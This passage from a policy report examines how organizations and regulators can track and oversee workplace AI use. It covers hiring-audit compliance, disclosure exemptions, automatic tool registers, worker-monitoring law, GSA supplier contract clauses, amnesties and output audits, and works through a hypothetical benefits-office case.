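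Lucas Wright and colleagues at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports tested the law by having students search the websites of 391 employers. In 2024 they reported finding 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3% of the employers. They could not conclude that lawbreaking was widespread, because an employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

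In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, because applicants who never get a notice have little reason to suspect they should have had one.

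If an organization can decide that a duty doesn't cover it without explaining why, outsiders can infer almost nothing from its silence, as with the Californian state bodies that declared no high-risk systems. New York could fix part of this by requiring employers that use any scoring tool and think they are exempt to publish a short statement explaining why. Some would still omit it, but inspectors would then have a reason to investigate employers that published neither an audit nor a statement.

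### Whether minor help should be exempt

The usual argument for exempting grammar correction and autocomplete is that people would ignore notices if they appeared on everything. The European Commission worries about this "banner blindness". It also considers a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" insufficient for telling people that they are interacting with AI.

A duty to disclose any use of AI can make it harder for a court to find AI-supplied citations. Take a hypothetical court that receives 1,000 filings. Lawyers used AI to correct the grammar in 900 of them, and in 50 of those it also supplied legal citations. A clerk has time to check 50 filings. If lawyers must declare any use of AI, the clerk gets 900 identical notices, and checking 50 of them at random will turn up about three filings with AI citations. If lawyers must declare only AI citations, and half of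 those who should do so fail to, the clerk gets 25 notices and can check them all.

A broad duty would work as well as the narrow one if each notice described what the AI did, because the clerk could then ignore the notices about grammar. But lawyers would have to write hundreds of statements that nobody needs, and many would probably copy a standard text that mentions everything.

The objection to the exemption is that it covers the influence people are least likely to notice, such as slanted autocomplete, which can affect even people who reject its suggestions. Article 50 exempts or can't cover most of that influence. Autocomplete doesn't count as interaction, its suggestions are too short to watermark, and a rejected suggestion leaves no text to label. The supplier's exemption for standard editing also applies to each change separately, so many minor changes can be exempt even if they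 share a slant.

This is a good reason not to treat exempt features as safe, but a weaker reason to require notices for them, because even explicit warnings of bias made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. A small label that only says a suggestion comes from AI seems unlikely to do better. Asking individuals to declare such suggestions would be even worse, since they would have to remember suggestions they barely noticed.

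The argument about too many notices doesn't apply to marks that only software reads, so suppliers could mark or log short suggestions without burdening readers. For plain text, the main obstacle is the technical difficulty of watermarking a few words. The European Commission expects the 200-token threshold to fall as methods improve. Even a perfect watermark would reveal only the suggestions that people kept.

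## Oversight that does not depend on users knowing

Inventories and disclosure duties fail when the person who should report AI use never noticed it. Employers can instead build their list of AI from technical records, require suppliers to announce and log new features, give staff approved tools so that they have less to hide, or check finished work regardless of how it was produced.

### Registers that update themselves

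Canale and Soulis argue for automatic detection because an organization can't approve, replace or shut down a tool it hasn't found. They cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems. After discovering these systems, organizations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest under the management of the IT department or the unit that used them.

Canale and Soulis think agents make detection more urgent because an agent can write scripts and install further tools that are also missing from any list. Suppose a company has 100 unlisted tools, and every ten of them lead to one new unlisted tool a month. After a year, the company will have about 180 if it finds and retires 5% of them each month, or about 54 if it retires 15%. Canale and Soulis use a model of this kind to show that growth depends on whether new tools appear faster than the organization retires old ones. They measured neither rate,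 so the model can't show whether the number of unlisted tools at a real company is growing.

An automatic register could use software that collects records every day from laptops, the sign-in system and suppliers' logs, and compares them with a catalog of known AI products. When the software finds a new product, it creates an entry with the date, the department and the number of users, and prompts a named person to add the purpose. If nobody uses the product for three months, it prompts that person to decide whether to retire the entry.

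The records need interpretation first, because a register that counted every trace as use would list AI that nobody was using. Agent Detector, the researchers' scanning program, found traces of eight AI tools on one researcher's laptop. Three were only folders belonging to software that was not installed, and the program labeled them correctly. With administrator rights, it also found two AI background services that run whether or not anyone uses the application.

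Somebody also has to maintain the catalog. Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of theirs lacked a range of internet addresses that the AI company Anthropic publishes. New agents also appeared after they designed it. They compare the upkeep to that of antivirus software.

The most serious weakness is that embedded features rarely leave a separate trace outside the supplier's own log. A register built from laptop and network records could be accurate to within a day about chatbots and agents but have no entry for Gmail's sentence completion.

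### What monitoring costs workers

Agent Detector doesn't read what people type, but hourly scans produce about 160 results a month for someone who works eight hours a day. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these results form a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

They also describe Europe's legal limits, which are among the strictest. Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for this sort of monitoring, usually its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. Consent rarely works because employees can't freely refuse. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a police force or benefits office would need a different basis. The employer must collect only the data it needs and tell employees about the monitoring. If it scans every laptop hourly, it will probably also have to assess the risks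 to employees' rights.

In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also inform and consult the works council, which represents employees, before introducing a way of monitoring them. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

These rules favor systems that record which tools people use, not what they type. That protects workers, but it also leaves investigators without what they may need most, such as the text that could have shown that the invented match in Birmingham came from Copilot.

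Employers also have to decide whether to tell people when their AI use is detected. Agent Detector shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, which gives someone acting in good faith a chance to learn the policy. But a person who sees one every hour about an approved tool may stop reading the notices. Microsoft's guidance for one of its discovery tools says instead that "end users are not notified or affected".

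Several of the Australian infrastructure leaders interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worried that heavy-handed controls would push AI use onto personal devices. Canale and Soulis make the same argument against blocking. The argument is plausible, but neither group measured the effect, and an employer can't test it using only its own records.

Suppose a company has 30 people who use chatbots on office computers and 10 who use them only on their phones. After the company blocks chatbots, 5 people still use them on office computers and 25 use them only on their phones. The network record shows an 83% drop, from 30 to 5, but actual use has fallen by 25%, from 40 to 30. The network record would look the same if nobody had switched to a phone.

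### Duties on suppliers

The supplier knows when it adds an AI feature, can deliver it switched off, and can store the feature's output. Under a full set of duties, the supplier would announce the feature a few weeks ahead, naming the model and the data it reads. The feature would arrive switched off, and the customer would test it on its own material before deciding whether to turn it on. After that, the supplier would store each output with the time and the user.

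Shipping features switched off is clearly possible, because Google already does it with Workspace's smart features in some countries.

GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, has written some of these duties into a proposed contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was meant for all contracts for AI capabilities. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June revision left out language models inside common products such as word processors, as well as those incidental to a contract's main purpose. The revision would therefore have exempted many embedded features.

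The final clause, in effect since October 19, covers some of them again. It applies to document and productivity tools if the language model is a "material feature" and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The supplier has seven days to report any material change to a product that makes its output noticeably more biased, weakens safeguards, or reduces performance or truthfulness (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time. If the government ends the contract for cause, the supplier may also have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

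The June draft also required at least 30 days' notice before planned changes such as replacing a model. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) describes the final clause as combining notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure, but warns that they may not have GSA's bargaining power.

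The seven-day duty covers only changes for the worse, which leaves a large gap. A supplier that adds automatic summaries to its software presumably considers them an improvement and may conclude that it has nothing to report.

The clause also applies only if the government uses the product's language model. If an agency buys software that has no AI and the supplier adds some a year later, the two could disagree about whether the clause applies. Contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. Neither Will nor Wiley mentions a requirement to deliver new features switched off.

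Suppliers have complained mostly about uncertainty. BSA, a software industry association, found it unclear whether the rules applied only to language models or also to systems that contain one. Many smaller suppliers also rent a model from a larger company and can't announce a change they haven't heard about. The June draft tried to solve this by extending duties through the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that this would have reached companies with no direct contract with the government. GSA then limited these duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

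Customers could also receive more notices than they can read. A company with 200 software products, each announcing one AI change a month, would get 2,400 notices a year. If one employee has to read them all, that person may miss the important ones even though every supplier complied.

### Approved tools and amnesties

Most of the Australian organizations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied preferred to offer staff an approved assistant. One participant said that without one, staff will "find a way to get the tools". Some organizations blocked public chatbots only after providing an alternative. Others granted exceptions to people who formally accepted the risk.

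An amnesty could help an employer choose which AI tools to provide. For a period such as a month, staff could report which AI they use, what they use it for and what data they put into it, without punishment. The employer would then approve some tools, replace others and explain why it is banning the rest. Many staff would have something to report, since in the 48,000-person study that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

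An amnesty can't uncover use that people didn't notice, and it can't cancel the employer's duties to others. In 2026, an employee at an American community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US securities regulator. An amnesty could have protected the employee from dismissal if they had come forward, but the bank still could not have promised to keep the upload secret.

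There is little evidence that approved tools work better than bans. Among the 27 Australian organizations, the only one that reported no unapproved AI use had blocked it early and comprehensively. If anything, this favors bans, but it is only one organization, and its leaders may not have known what staff did on their phones. Elsewhere, approved assistants had not fully replaced public chatbots.

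Netskope's records come closest to measuring a change in behavior. As its customers introduced official AI applications, the share of AI users who used personal ones fell from 78% to 47% in a year. But the records include no comparison group of organizations that had not introduced official applications, and the decline has since stopped.

One reason it might stop is that official tools can be awkward to use. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) describes a Ricoh survey in which 45% of workers said they used unapproved AI at least monthly to work faster, and 53% blamed approved tools for creating extra work and friction. Ricoh sells workplace technology, so it benefits if employers conclude that they need better tools. Emmanuelle Vaast, a management professor at McGill University, told the magazine that IT departments tend to focus on security when they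 approve tools, and that personnel managers and employees should be involved too. She doesn't think employers should approve everything employees ask for.

Canale and Soulis support their claim that a ban alone doesn't solve the problem by citing a mathematical model. In it, Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, calculate how well an employer can govern AI that staff use through personal accounts. They start from the protection that existing safety frameworks offer on paper and estimate that an employer with no technical controls can't enforce about 77% of what it needs. The gap then shrinks as the employer adds seven types of security software, such as programs that block websites or stop confidential data from leaving:

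gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven types in use).

An employer with all seven has a gap of about 0.08. Bello and Hastings treat a ban as providing none of the seven, so the gap under a ban stays at 0.77.

The result therefore follows from how Bello and Hastings define a ban. A company that enforced its ban with software that blocks websites would have one of the seven types, and its gap would fall to about 0.67. They argue that bans fail because they don't address why people turn to personal tools. This may be true, but the equation doesn't include people's motives. Bello and Hastings describe the model as directional and not empirical, and it should not count as evidence that bans fail.

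To measure the effect directly, a company could give an approved assistant to half its departments, chosen at random, three months before the rest, and compare the use of personal chatbots in the two halves. It would also need an anonymous survey, since network records miss chatbot use on phones.

### Checking finished work

A lawyer is responsible for a false citation whether it came from a chatbot, an assistant or her own memory. In the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca*, an attorney filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the court imposed sanctions. Catching the error required someone to look up the decisions. Bello and Hastings point out that software designed to stop data leaks could not have caught it, because no confidential information had left the firm.

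Supporters of outcome-based oversight would extend this principle to ordinary office work. An organization first decides what counts as an error. It then takes a random sample of finished work, plus extra cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A reviewer repeats the important steps from the original documents without seeing any AI summary, because relying on the same summary could lead to the same mistake. The organization corrects any errors it finds and looks for the cause.

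This approach needs no definition of AI. If a reviewer at West Midlands Police had tried to confirm each claim in the paper about Maccabi Tel Aviv, the claim about a match against West Ham would have failed within minutes. The chief constable's belief that it came from a Google search would not have affected the result.

Some harms leave no error in the finished work. Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant entered material about his legal strategy into a consumer AI assistant. The court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect that material. A reviewer could have read every document the defendant produced and found nothing wrong, because the harm came from what he typed into the assistant.

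Checking is also slow and expensive. Vaast warns that AI may speed up one person's work while creating more checking for others, and a serious audit adds to that. Checking can be unfair if an employer holds a worker responsible for errors caused by a feature she didn't ask for and couldn't turn off, because the supplier and her employer decided she would have it. Fairness would require finding out why an error occurred before deciding who is responsible.

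### Automatic summaries at a benefits office

Suppose 40 caseworkers at a federal benefits office decide 2,000 applications a month. Their case-management software had no AI when the office bought it two years ago. Then an update places an automatic summary above every file.

In 2% of files, the summary omits something decisive, such as a second medical condition. The caseworkers notice half of these omissions. The other half lead to 20 wrong decisions a month, or 1% of all files, in addition to the 60 errors the office was already making. These figures are invented.

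| Approach | What the office would find | When | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic register | A new feature with 40 users, if the supplier's log feeds the register | The first day, or never | Caseworkers, whose activity the log records |
| Supplier duties | The feature and, with a test, probably its omissions | Before any caseworker sees a summary | The supplier, the office, and applicants who wait longer |
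| Approved tools and an amnesty | Nothing about the summaries | Never | Nobody, in this case |
| Audit of finished decisions | Some of the wrong decisions | Weeks or months later | Applicants wrongly refused in the meantime, and the office |

The network record would look the same before and after the update, because the software still connects to the same supplier. A supplier's log could add the feature to the register on the first day, with counts of users and summaries. Somebody would then have to realize that a feature called "summaries" could affect who gets a benefit. The log might also show how long each caseworker keeps a file open, which her manager could use for purposes unrelated to AI.

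With notice and a feature that arrives switched off, the office could try the summaries on 200 old files before using them. If 2% of summaries omit something decisive, the chance of finding at least one such omission is

1 − 0.98^200 = about 98%.

Testing has drawbacks even if the supplier pays for it. If good summaries would save ten minutes per file, a two-month delay means about 670 more hours of work for caseworkers and a longer wait for some applicants.

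The GSA clause might not give the office this opportunity. The contract is older than the clause, so the clause would apply only if a contracting officer had added it. Even then, the supplier might not regard a new feature as a change for the worse. If it reported the change on the seventh day, the caseworkers would already have decided roughly 500 applications, five of them wrongly because of the summaries.

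Providing approved tools and offering an amnesty don't help here because the caseworkers are already using the software their employer gave them. An amnesty might reveal that one of them also pastes files into a personal chatbot, which is worth knowing but is a different problem.

Suppose the office also audits 100 decisions a month by rereading the whole file for each. The first month's audit would have about a 63% chance of including at least one error caused by the summaries. But the auditors would typically find about four errors a month, up from about three before the update, which wouldn't look unusual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, they would need about 5,300 decisions from before the update and as many from after it. At 100 a month, collecting the second group would take more than four years.

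They could find the cause much sooner by comparing each wrong decision with the summary the caseworker saw. A single summary that left out a medical condition would be enough to make them suspicious, and they could then check others for similar omissions. But they can do this only if the supplier or the office has kept the summaries.
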